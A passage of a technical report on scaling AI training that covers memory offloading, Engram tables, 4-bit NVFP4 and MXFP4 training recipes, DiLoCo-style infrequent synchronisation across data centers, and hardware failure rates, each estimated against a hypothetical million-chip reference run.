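DeepSeek has since used Engram in a large model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion ordinary parameters and another 196 billion in two Engram modules, trained on 45 trillion tokens. Each module looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens, using eight hash functions for each length. Each function has its own table of about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. Each pipeline stage fetches the rows for a whole training step before the step starts and sends the gradients back after the backward pass, so neither transfer interrupts the pipeline much.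 DeepSeek stores the tables in 8 bits. Adam would have taken up too much memory for them because it keeps two running averages, so DeepSeek used an update that needs only one. At four bytes per parameter, the second average would have needed nearly 800 GB.

At the scale of the reference run, the main benefit in training could be less traffic. If the model put a quarter of its 18 trillion inactive parameters into such tables, the gradients of the remaining parameters would amount to 31 TB per step instead of 40. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads about 12 KB from its tables per token, and at that rate a batch of 100 million tokens would require reading 1.2 TB. The gradients for those rows would be of similar size, much less than the 9 TB saved. No one has published a test at this scale, and a table of 4.5 trillion parameters would be more than 20 times as large as DeepSeek's.

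### Where saved memory became speed

Yan and colleagues report one case in which offloading made training faster. Without offloading, they trained Alibaba's sparse model Qwen3-235B at 800 TFLOP/s per GPU, with its attention matrices split over two GPUs. Offloading activations freed enough memory to keep those matrices whole and to spread the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 16. Throughput rose by 15% to 920 TFLOP/s per GPU. Memory use was about the same, at 172 GB before and 175 GB after, because the new layout used the memory that offloading had freed. The two layout changes were made together, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

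The same effect appears when DeepSeek-V3 is trained on H100s. Overlapping most of the expert exchanges with computation requires extra buffers, which fit on an H100 only because 8-bit storage had shrunk the activations. On GB200s, which have more than twice the memory, Yan and colleagues could use four pipeline stages instead of eight and recompute one kind of operation instead of four.

### Small clusters and large ones

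These methods arguably matter most to developers with few chips. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes training on gaming cards, where memory is the main difficulty. Its software recomputes all activations and stores the layer inputs needed for this in host memory. Other systems for such cards also offload gradients and weights, and run the optimizer on the CPU.

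Nvidia's measurements come from clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs, and most of the savings would shrink on a million chips. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, each GPU handles a text of 4,096 tokens at a time. In the reference run, 64 chips share a portion of 1,560 tokens, or about 24 tokens per chip. The reference run's layers are wider, but its activations still take up gigabytes per chip, compared with more than a hundred gigabytes in the DeepSeek-V3 example.

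Recent large runs still used several of these methods. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with sharding, Muon and selective recomputation. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than any model in Nvidia's tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describe models that Nvidia trained with 4-bit arithmetic in most layers. The 4-bit format can also shrink stored activations. The RoundPipe paper notes that developers use recomputation even on data-center clusters with enough memory.

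Memory could also become tight again in the largest runs if developers use longer texts or larger batches. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on texts of up to one million tokens. By the formula for dense layers, the activations for one such text would take 109 TB in the reference model, or 106 GB per chip if a single copy of the model had to hold them. A sparse model would need at least twice as much. Together with 78 GB of weights and gradients, the activations would exceed the chip's memory, so the run would have to recompute activations or split each text over several copies.

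DeepSeek's batch for V4.1-Flash was 100.6 million tokens, almost the same as the reference run's. A batch of one billion tokens would give each chip ten times as many tokens per step. If the developer used them to make each portion larger, each expert would receive about 1,560 tokens at a time, more than three times what a Rubin needs to reach its 8-bit peak. Activations under the one-forward-one-backward schedule would then grow from 2.7 to 27 GB per chip by the dense formula, or to about 135 GB with 64 small experts per token. Selective recomputation would again free a useful amount of memory at that size.

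## Training with fewer bits per number

Halving the number of bits in a weight, activation or gradient halves the memory it takes and the time needed to send it. Recent chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. A B300 multiplies matrices about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, and six times as fast in 4. But shorter numbers are less precise, and rounding errors can slow or stop a model's learning.

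### From 16 bits to 4

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa divides the interval up to the next power into equal steps. More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits make the steps smaller.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4e38 | 0.0000001 |
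| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4e38 | 0.008 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The 4-bit format has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The numbers in a training run vary far more than that, so the software divides each matrix into blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. It chooses the factor so that the largest number in the block lands near the top of the format's range.

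MXFP8 and MXFP4, two formats from an open standard, group numbers into blocks of 32, each with a scale factor that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale factor in E4M3, which can also represent values between powers of two. A further 32-bit factor for the whole matrix keeps the block factors within E4M3's range. Including its share of the block factor, each number takes 8.25 bits in MXFP8, 4.25 in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4.

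Suppose a block contains just four numbers: 0.2, 1.1, −2.4 and 4.5. The largest should become 6, so the NVFP4 factor is 4.5/6 = 0.75. MXFP4 has to round this up to 1, the next power of two.

| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.2 | 1.1 | −2.4 | 4.5 |
| Divided by 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.47 | −3.2 | 6 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 6 |
| Multiplied by 0.75 (NVFP4 result) | 0.375 | 1.125 | −2.25 | 4.5 |
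| MXFP4 result, with a factor of 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

NVFP4 is closer for all four numbers. Nvidia compared the formats in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) by training an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. Its loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss.

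### Keeping 4-bit training stable

When Nvidia used plain NVFP4 in every linear layer (a layer that multiplies activations by a weight matrix), its models diverged early in training, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. Its recipe has four parts, each addressing a different problem.

**Sensitive layers.** The last layers need more range and accuracy than 4 bits provide, and their weight gradients tend to have the largest rounding errors. In a model with 12 billion parameters, Nvidia kept the first two and last eight of 62 blocks, which contain 16% of the linear layers, in BF16. A later test suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough. Attention scores, normalisation, embeddings and the output layer also stay in 16 or 32 bits.

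An outlier can make the smaller numbers that share its factor round to zero. If the last number in the example were 45 instead of 4.5, the factor would be 7.5, and both 0.2 and 1.1 would round to zero. A Hadamard transform, a rotation that only adds and subtracts numbers and rescales the result, spreads an outlier over its neighbours. For example, it turns 0, 0, 0 and 8 into 4, −4, −4 and 4. The software rotates both matrices in a multiplication, so the rotations cancel out apart from rounding. The transform can also create an outlier, because it turns 4, −4, −4 and 4 back into 0, 0, 0 and 8. Nvidia flips some signs at random to make this less likely. Nvidia rotates only the inputs to the weight-gradient calculation, because rotating the inputs to the other calculations made a smaller model worse.

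**Biased gradients.** If the nearest available values are 0 and 0.5, ordinary rounding turns every gradient of 0.1 into 0, so many small gradients in the same direction have no effect. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. The individual errors are larger, but they largely average out over the many tokens in a batch. Nvidia applies stochastic rounding only to gradients. A 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when Nvidia used it on weights or activations.

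Block scaling can round the same weight to different values in the forward and backward passes. Tensor cores need the numbers in a block to lie along the dimension they sum, which is one side of the weight matrix in the forward pass and the other side in the backward pass. Each weight would therefore belong to a different block in each pass. If its two rounded values differ, the gradient is for a slightly different function from the one the forward pass calculated. Two-dimensional scaling gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single factor, so each weight has only one rounded value. The drawback is that the largest of 256 weights now sets the factor, instead of the largest of 16.

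Later work from Nvidia and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria casts doubt on the last part. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) replaced two-dimensional scaling with scaling in rows of 16 and rounded the weights again for the backward pass. These changes, combined with larger rotations and a less noisy way of removing bias from gradients, gave a lower loss than the original recipe. They still had to keep some layers in BF16, because their 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers used 4 bits.

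There is at least one exception. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. The model's unusual design normalises its internal values, which may make it more tolerant of rounding.

Weights can also oscillate. The optimizer updates a 32-bit master weight, but the matrix multiplication uses a rounded copy. If the scaled master weight moves from 2.49 to 2.51, the rounded copy jumps from 2 to 3, and it may jump back at the next step. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how far the two versions of each weight have moved over 200 steps. If the rounded copy has moved more than four times as far, the method sets the master weight to the rounded value. In a sparse model with 20 billion parameters, this reduced the gap to BF16 from 0.0135 to 0.0067.

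### Results from training runs

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2024, and Wang and colleagues count it among the results that made 8-bit training credible for frontier models. Nvidia followed DeepSeek's method to train an 8-bit baseline for its 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model. Nvidia trained both models on 10 trillion tokens.

The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit baseline's for most of the run. The gap widened to just over 1.5% in the last fifth of training, when Nvidia lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The two models scored about the same on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding they averaged 56.7% and 59.5% respectively, a difference that Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

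*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the largest 4-bit pre-training run with published details, in which Nvidia trained a sparse model on 20 trillion tokens. Repeating the whole run in BF16 for comparison would have been expensive, so at three points Nvidia switched a copy of the current model to BF16 and continued training for 74 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
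|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 12B model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit training | just over 1.5% |
| Nemotron-H, improved recipe | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, improved recipe | 31.6 billion (3.2 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | Short BF16 branches | under 0.4% on average |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra could be too low, because each BF16 branch started from weights that had already trained in 4 bits and ran for less than 0.4% of the full token count. The third branch also ended with a gap of only 0.03% because both versions were diverging.

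That divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching to BF16 did not fix it, so 4-bit arithmetic in the later steps was probably not the direct cause. Nvidia went back to the 15-trillion-token point, began lowering the learning rate earlier than planned and stopped at 20 trillion. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, the run took 6.6e24 FLOP, and the reference run is about 1,200 times larger.

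Small experiments do not reliably predict the results of runs of this length. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. The test by Wang and colleagues covered about 2 billion tokens. A correction for outliers in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59%, but that result came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on only 60 billion tokens.

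Developers can recover much of the lost accuracy by returning to higher precision near the end of training. When Nvidia switched its 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the loss matched the 8-bit baseline. Switching only the forward pass during that period, which put about 6% of all the computation in BF16, reduced the gap in loss from 1.5% to 0.5%.

Speed gains have been modest so far. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a gain of about 20% over BF16. *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes using NVFP4 for the forward pass of the model's experts and MXFP8 for backward passes, which made pre-training 8% faster than using MXFP8 throughout.

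Part of the reason is that much of the work stays in higher precision. If 16% of a B300's matrix arithmetic remained in BF16 and the rest ran six times as fast, the total would still take 0.16 + 0.84/6 = 30% of the original time. Attention, normalisation and the conversion to 4 bits add more time. To set the scaling factor for a whole matrix, the chip has to read the matrix once to find its largest number and again to scale it.

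A small gap in loss can cancel out gains of this size. In Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats, closing a gap of one percentage point in loss took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a 0.4% gap would take about 14% more tokens. This is a rough conversion from one small model, and larger runs usually need more additional data to lower the loss by the same amount.

### Arithmetic and transfers in one layer

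Faster arithmetic leaves less time in which to hide communication. The table shows the size of this effect for a forward pass through the expert block of Kimi K2.7 Code, with 4,096 tokens on each of 64 B300s in one rack. The figures are for chips computing at their peak rate and NVLink running at full speed.

| Format of the arithmetic | Arithmetic | Exchanges in 16 bits | Exchanges in the same format |
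|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.30 ms | 1.03 ms | 1.03 ms |
| MXFP8 | 0.65 ms | 1.03 ms | 0.53 ms |
| NVFP4 | 0.22 ms | 1.03 ms | 0.29 ms |

If arithmetic and exchanges overlap perfectly, the block takes 1.30 milliseconds with BF16, the same time as its arithmetic alone. Moving only the arithmetic to 8 bits reduces the time to 1.03 milliseconds, and moving it to 4 bits saves no more time. If the exchanges shrink too, the block takes 0.65 milliseconds at 8 bits and 0.29 at 4.

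Even when compressed, the exchanges take longer than the arithmetic at 4 bits. The B300 calculates six times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, but NVFP4 numbers are only 3.6 times smaller. Over the network port, compressed exchanges would take 2.6 milliseconds, which is 12 times as long as the arithmetic, compared with 7 times as long in BF16.

Memory traffic also limits the speedup. With 156 tokens per expert, the reference run's B300s already spend time waiting for weights to arrive from memory when they train in 8 bits. Moving to NVFP4 would triple the peak rate but speed up these multiplications by at most 1.8 times, because the weights take up only 1.8 times fewer bytes. The training state hardly shrinks. Of its 16 bytes per parameter, 4-bit arithmetic affects only the 2-byte working copy of the weight, and some runs still keep that copy in BF16.

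Training in 4 bits would make the gradient exchange a much bigger problem for the reference run. If all the run's arithmetic used 4 bits at 40% utilization, a step would take 0.2 seconds instead of 1.2, but sending 16-bit gradients over the network ports would still take 0.8 seconds. Two sites would have to exchange gradients at 1.6 Pb/s instead of 270 Tb/s.

Most published recipes do not compress gradients this far. Nvidia's 2025 recipe sums them in 32 bits, both within a chip and across copies of the model, and uses BF16 for tensor-parallel exchanges. *Dory1.0-4B* also describes 32-bit gradient reduction. In 32 bits, the reference run's gradient exchange would take 1.6 seconds.

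While training Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia began adding up the output layer's gradients on each chip in BF16, a 16-bit format, to prepare for sending gradients in BF16. The format has so few mantissa bits that adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,000. The model had two extra modules that predicted tokens further ahead, and their contributions to the output layer's gradient were small enough to be lost in this rounding. Training diverged at around 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia made it stable again by going back to an earlier version and restoring 32-bit gradients.

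Activations may be easier to compress, because the receiving chip often rounds them before multiplying anyway. After faster arithmetic made communication a bottleneck, Thinking Machines Lab compressed it.

### How low precision can go on long runs

The Chinchilla study describes the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens as

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *E* is the part that no model can remove and the other letters are constants. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, propose that training in lower precision has the same effect as reducing *N*. Precision then does not change the last term, so more tokens always help and the penalty for low precision stays about the same size. A developer could make up for it with a larger model, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that training a larger model in lower precision may be the best use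 of a fixed amount of compute.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) disputes this. The earlier law fitted the paper's experiments poorly, particularly at low precision. The paper proposes a law that treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately. Under this law, more data makes a low-precision model worse beyond a certain number of training tokens. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise that limit.

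Kumar and colleagues also find that extra data can harm a model, but only when a developer rounds the model after training. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites a similar result: fully trained models lost more accuracy from such rounding than undertrained ones. A model that trains in 4 bits can adapt to the rounding as it learns, so these results do not set a limit for 4-bit pre-training.

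The two laws have very different implications for a run of 650 trillion tokens, and results from large runs don't show which is right. If the ratio of tokens to parameters matters, Nemotron 3 Ultra is an encouraging precedent. It trained on 36 tokens per parameter, or 364 per active parameter, compared with 33 and 325 in the reference run. The gap to its BF16 branches was nearly the same at 5 trillion tokens (0.33%) as at 10 trillion (0.34%). But the reference run has more than 30 times as many tokens in total, and when Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every linear layer, the gap grew throughout training. Theory is of little help, since understanding of the subject is still mainly empirical, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026).

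### Chips with 4-bit units

Low-precision training depends partly on hardware support. Blackwell's tensor cores multiply 4-bit numbers directly, apply the two block factors to each partial result and add them up in 32 bits. The chips can also do stochastic rounding in hardware. The AMD MI300X that Wang and colleagues used has no 4-bit units, so their software rounded numbers to 4 bits and converted them back for ordinary 16-bit multiplication. This reproduced the rounding errors without any speedup.

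The gain also varies between chips. Moving from 8 to 4 bits triples the peak rate of a B300 but only doubles that of a Rubin. Compressing data before sending it doesn't require 4-bit units, so developers can also use it on older chips.

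## Synchronising less often

Sending gradients in fewer bits makes each exchange smaller, but two sites that train one model together still have to exchange them after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets the sites train separately for many steps before merging their results, so the link between them carries far less data. DiLoCo changes the result of training, which sharding and recomputation leave essentially unchanged, so the model may turn out worse.

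### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo divides the cluster into learners, which are groups of chips, often whole sites, that each train on their own share of the data. If the reference run used two sites as learners, each would have half a million accelerators holding 500 copies of the model. The copies within each learner would still exchange gradients at every step.

1. All learners start with the same weights.
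2. Each learner takes *H* ordinary training steps, usually with AdamW. With *M* learners, each processes 1/*M* of the batch.
3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The learners average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies this average to the starting weights. Every learner continues from the result but keeps its own AdamW averages.

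The outer optimizer uses momentum, a running sum *v* of earlier changes. If Δ is the average outer gradient, *μ* the momentum setting and *η* the outer learning rate, then in each round

*v* = *μ* × (previous *v*) + Δ

new weight = old weight − *η* × (Δ + *μv*).

*Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) gives the published settings as *η* = 0.7 and *μ* = 0.9. Suppose a weight starts the first round at 1.00, and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. The outer optimizer moves the weight further, to 0.894. DiLoCo's inventors found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

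### How much bandwidth it saves

If *M* sites form a ring, the average rate at which each one has to send data is

2(*M* − 1)/*M* × *N* × *b* / (*H* × *t*),

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of bits sent for each and *t* the duration of a step. For the reference run on two sites, with 16 bits per parameter and *H* = 50, this is 320 terabits every 60 seconds, or 5.3 Tb/s. Exchanging gradients at every step takes 270 Tb/s. With eight sites, each would have to send 9.3 Tb/s.

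These figures are averages, but the basic method sends everything at once while the chips wait. To keep the chips idle for no more than 5% of the time, the two sites would have to finish the exchange in 3 seconds, which takes 107 Tb/s. Synchronising at every step would take only 2.5 times as much bandwidth.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a simulation of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. If the chips could spend half their time waiting, *H* = 50 reduced the bandwidth needed from 324 to 7.5 gigabits per second. If they had to compute 95% of the time, the bandwidth needed fell only from 687 to 127 gigabits per second.

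Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, solves this problem by dividing the model into fragments and sending them in turn. The learners also keep training while a fragment is on its way. If the reference run sent a fiftieth of the model at each step and allowed two steps for delivery, the load on the link would be a steady 5.3 Tb/s. A coast-to-coast round trip of 43 milliseconds would take up less than 2% of the 2.4 seconds available. The learners receive slightly outdated values, but short delays hardly affect the model's quality.

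### Smaller and looser exchanges

Learners can also compress the outer gradients. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google test of this on a 2-billion-parameter model. Reducing each number from 16 to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. At 4 bits, the reference run's two sites would need only 1.3 Tb/s.

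The savings multiply. For a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, with steps of one second and chips that compute 90% of the time, Douillard and colleagues simulated the following requirements:

| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Gradient exchange at every step | 183 Gb/s |
| Fragments sent in turn, *H* = 24 | 3.0 Gb/s |
| The same with 4-bit outer gradients | 0.75 Gb/s |

SparseLoCo, another variant, shrinks the exchange by sending only some of the numbers in each outer gradient. MuLoCo replaces AdamW with Muon inside each learner. Douillard and colleagues mention MuLoCo as a possible route to stronger compression.

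Other variants relax the requirement that all learners finish a round with identical weights. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), learners mix the previous round's weights in the background, and the chips wait only for the exchange of the latest outer gradients. The learners' weights then differ slightly, and the experiments examine how far they can differ before training becomes unstable. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) keeps the algorithm unchanged but lets a scheduler postpone merges, which is useful when training shares infrastructure with models serving customers.

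### Learners that do not wait for one another

A slow learner still delays the others in all but the loosest of these methods. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this with a separate program, the syncer, which runs on CPUs and holds the shared version of the weights.

At every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since its last update. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then for a short grace period so that others can join. Its length depends on how much spare time the exchange leaves within the steps allowed for it. The syncer then collects the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their changes and sends out the new values. Each learner keeps training in the meantime and replaces its own fragment when the new one arrives.

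Learners that have done more work count for more. The syncer weights each by

tokens × (tokens / steps).

A learner that has taken half as many steps as another, with the same batch size, gets half the weight. If it has instead taken the same number of steps with half the batch size, it gets a quarter of the weight, because it has processed half as much data and its updates are noisier.

Douillard and colleagues tested the grace period by training a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two types of TPU that ran at different speeds. The model's average score on vision tests was 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight learners, but 25.7 when it merged as soon as one had reported. Adding the grace period to the second method raised the score to 37.0 without making the chips wait.

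Merging many learners makes the combined update too small, because their outer gradients are almost perpendicular to one another. Averaging *M* of them gives a change only about 1/√*M* as long as a single learner's, or a quarter as long with 16 learners. Google's solution is to average the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

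A decoupled run can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. Douillard and colleagues started with four learners and added four more for periods that covered half of the total computation. Training took 75% of the original time, the best possible result for that amount of extra hardware. Ordinary data-parallel training took 102% because it had to stop to copy the model to the new chips and then exchange gradients over slow links.

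### What it costs in model quality

Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings for each. They then used the fitted trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The learners synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how far the loss was above or below that of data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

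| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Splitting training between learners harms larger models less, and the larger models did better with two learners than with data-parallel training. But a single learner, which has no others to exchange data with, also beat data-parallel training at every size, so the outer momentum evidently improves training by itself. A developer with one large site could use it too, which makes the single learner the fairer comparison. Compared with a single learner, two learners did no worse at 10 billion parameters, and four did about 0.5% worse. At 2.4 billion, eight learners did 1.5% worse.

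The trend with model size may also be weakening. According to the study's fitted curves, four learners should overtake data-parallel training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion they were still 0.3% behind, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion. The 10-billion-parameter runs used predicted settings, so better tuning might have closed the gap. By the rough conversion used above for 4-bit training, closing a 0.3% gap would take about 10% more tokens.

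Synchronising less often raises the loss further, but the effect is smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues tried values of *H* up to 300. They also trained on up to 320 tokens per parameter, close to the reference run's 325 per active parameter, and the comparison between the methods hardly changed. These long runs used models of at most 2.4 billion parameters.

Douillard and colleagues compared eight decoupled learners with data-parallel training on larger amounts of data. The scores below are averages over seven text tests and seven vision tests, from training runs without simulated failures.

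| Model | Training tokens | Text: data-parallel / decoupled | Vision: data-parallel / decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, dense | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 2 billion, dense | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion, dense | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 5 billion, dense | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| 9 billion, dense | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
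| Sparse, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

Neither method scores consistently higher. The sparse result is encouraging because each learner can balance the load on its experts only over its own data. But test scores are too noisy to reveal a difference of a few tenths of a percent in loss. For example, after identical further training, the decoupled version of the 5-billion-parameter model scored higher than the ordinary one on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4).

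Douillard and colleagues also acknowledge a conflicting result from 2025, when Acker and colleagues found that their version of DiLoCo was worse than data-parallel training. The Google team believes this shows how important it is to get the method right during pre-training.

### Runs over long distances

Google claimed in 2023 that DiLoCo with eight workers needed 500 times less communication than fully synchronous training and performed about as well, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다*. An open-source version, OpenDiLoCo, later trained a 1-billion-parameter model across two continents, with the chips computing 90 to 95% of the time.

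Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run had eight learners, and its steps took about as long as when all eight were in one data center. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large data-parallel run would have arranged more bandwidth. The reference model is about 1,700 times larger, so it needs terabits per second even with DiLoCo.

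Groups outside the large AI companies have reported bigger models. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connections. The company, which sells decentralised computing, made the claim in a press release responding to publicity for a rival. It also said it would train the model again in public and publish the weights and benchmarks.

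The rival was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that 70 contributors trained over the internet. According to the Fair Observer opinion article *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a project called Pluralis ran distributed training of an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, some of them in gaming computers.

These runs are good evidence that training over slow links can work, but weaker evidence about model quality, because a parameter count does not show how long a model trained or whether data-parallel training would have made it better. Google's largest direct comparison, the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3e22 FLOP, and the reference run is 260,000 times larger.

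### Objections from production

In their work on training across buildings, Li and colleagues at Meta avoid such methods. They consider only lossless solutions, meaning ones that do not alter the result of training, so as not to affect the work of the teams that optimise and debug the models.

Debugging is especially hard when learners do not wait for one another. The result then depends on which learners reported in time, so repeating a run can produce different weights. Google's software therefore records the order of messages, merges and failures, and can replay this record to reproduce the original weights bit for bit.

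Replay helps engineers reproduce a fault, but they still have to find its cause. Nvidia could not explain why Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged, and DiLoCo would have added several more possible causes, including outdated fragments and the outer optimizer. Meta's concern therefore also applies to synchronous DiLoCo, though less strongly.

Tuning is a smaller obstacle. DiLoCo adds the outer learning rate, *H* and the number of learners to the settings a developer must choose. Testing many combinations on a frontier model would be too expensive, but Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate depends on *H* and the number of learners and hardly on model size, so a developer can find it with small models. It is unknown whether this holds for models a thousand times larger.

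Each learner also needs a complete set of weights and optimizer values. This is no obstacle for a site with hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but it matters more to volunteers. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 TB, which is more than 14 H100s can hold. 0G Labs avoids this by splitting the model across several nodes.

The reference run may not need DiLoCo, which is the strongest argument against using it. Meta is building links with more than 50 times the capacity needed to exchange gradients at every step, and even in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, exchanging them that often adds less than 5% to the training time. For a developer who can lay dedicated fibre, using DiLoCo would therefore risk a worse model to save a small part of the budget.

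Synchronising less often is more useful when sites lack bandwidth. Sites that a developer rents, or can use only at night, may have no dedicated fibre. Faster training steps also raise the bandwidth requirement. If the reference run used 4-bit arithmetic throughout, its two sites would need 1.6 Pb/s, and synchronising every 50 steps (*H* = 50) would reduce this to 32 Tb/s.

### What stays the same inside each site

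DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between learners. Tensor-parallel and expert exchanges still happen in every layer, move the same amount of data and need equally fast links. Each learner must also still run its steps one after another, and with the same total batch, the reference run would still take 6.5 million steps.

Larger batches could reduce that number. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than data-parallel training does. From fitted curves, they estimated that the best batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model with two learners is about 2.4 times the best data-parallel batch size. If a similar ratio held for frontier models, a run could finish in fewer steps. But the ratio compares the batch sizes that gave the lowest loss, which are not the same as critical batch sizes, and no one has published a test on a frontier model.

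DiLoCo with only a few learners also does little to reduce network traffic inside a site. With eight learners, each chip in the reference run would still send about 78 GB of gradients per step, because a ring of 125 copies needs almost as much traffic per chip as a ring of 1,000.

To remove that exchange, each of the 1,000 copies would have to be a separate learner. Douillard and colleagues already saw slightly worse results with 16 learners. Each copy would also have its own optimizer values. The copies could then no longer divide these values among themselves, so the training state would not fit in the chips' memory.

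## Failures, slow chips and power swings

When chips exchange gradients at every step, the all-reduce can't finish until every copy of the model has contributed, and each copy needs all its chips. A dead chip therefore stops the whole job, and a slow one delays every step. The chips also compute and wait at the same moments, so a site's power draw can rise and fall by a large fraction within seconds.

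### How often something breaks

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a smaller training cluster. That is about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the reference run would be interrupted every three minutes.

Newer figures fall on both sides of that rate. Two come from Meta's later clusters, which *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes. The conversion assumes eight GPUs per server.

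| Cluster | Reported failures | Same rate on 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | One every 3.0 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 17 in 55 days | One every 2.3 minutes |
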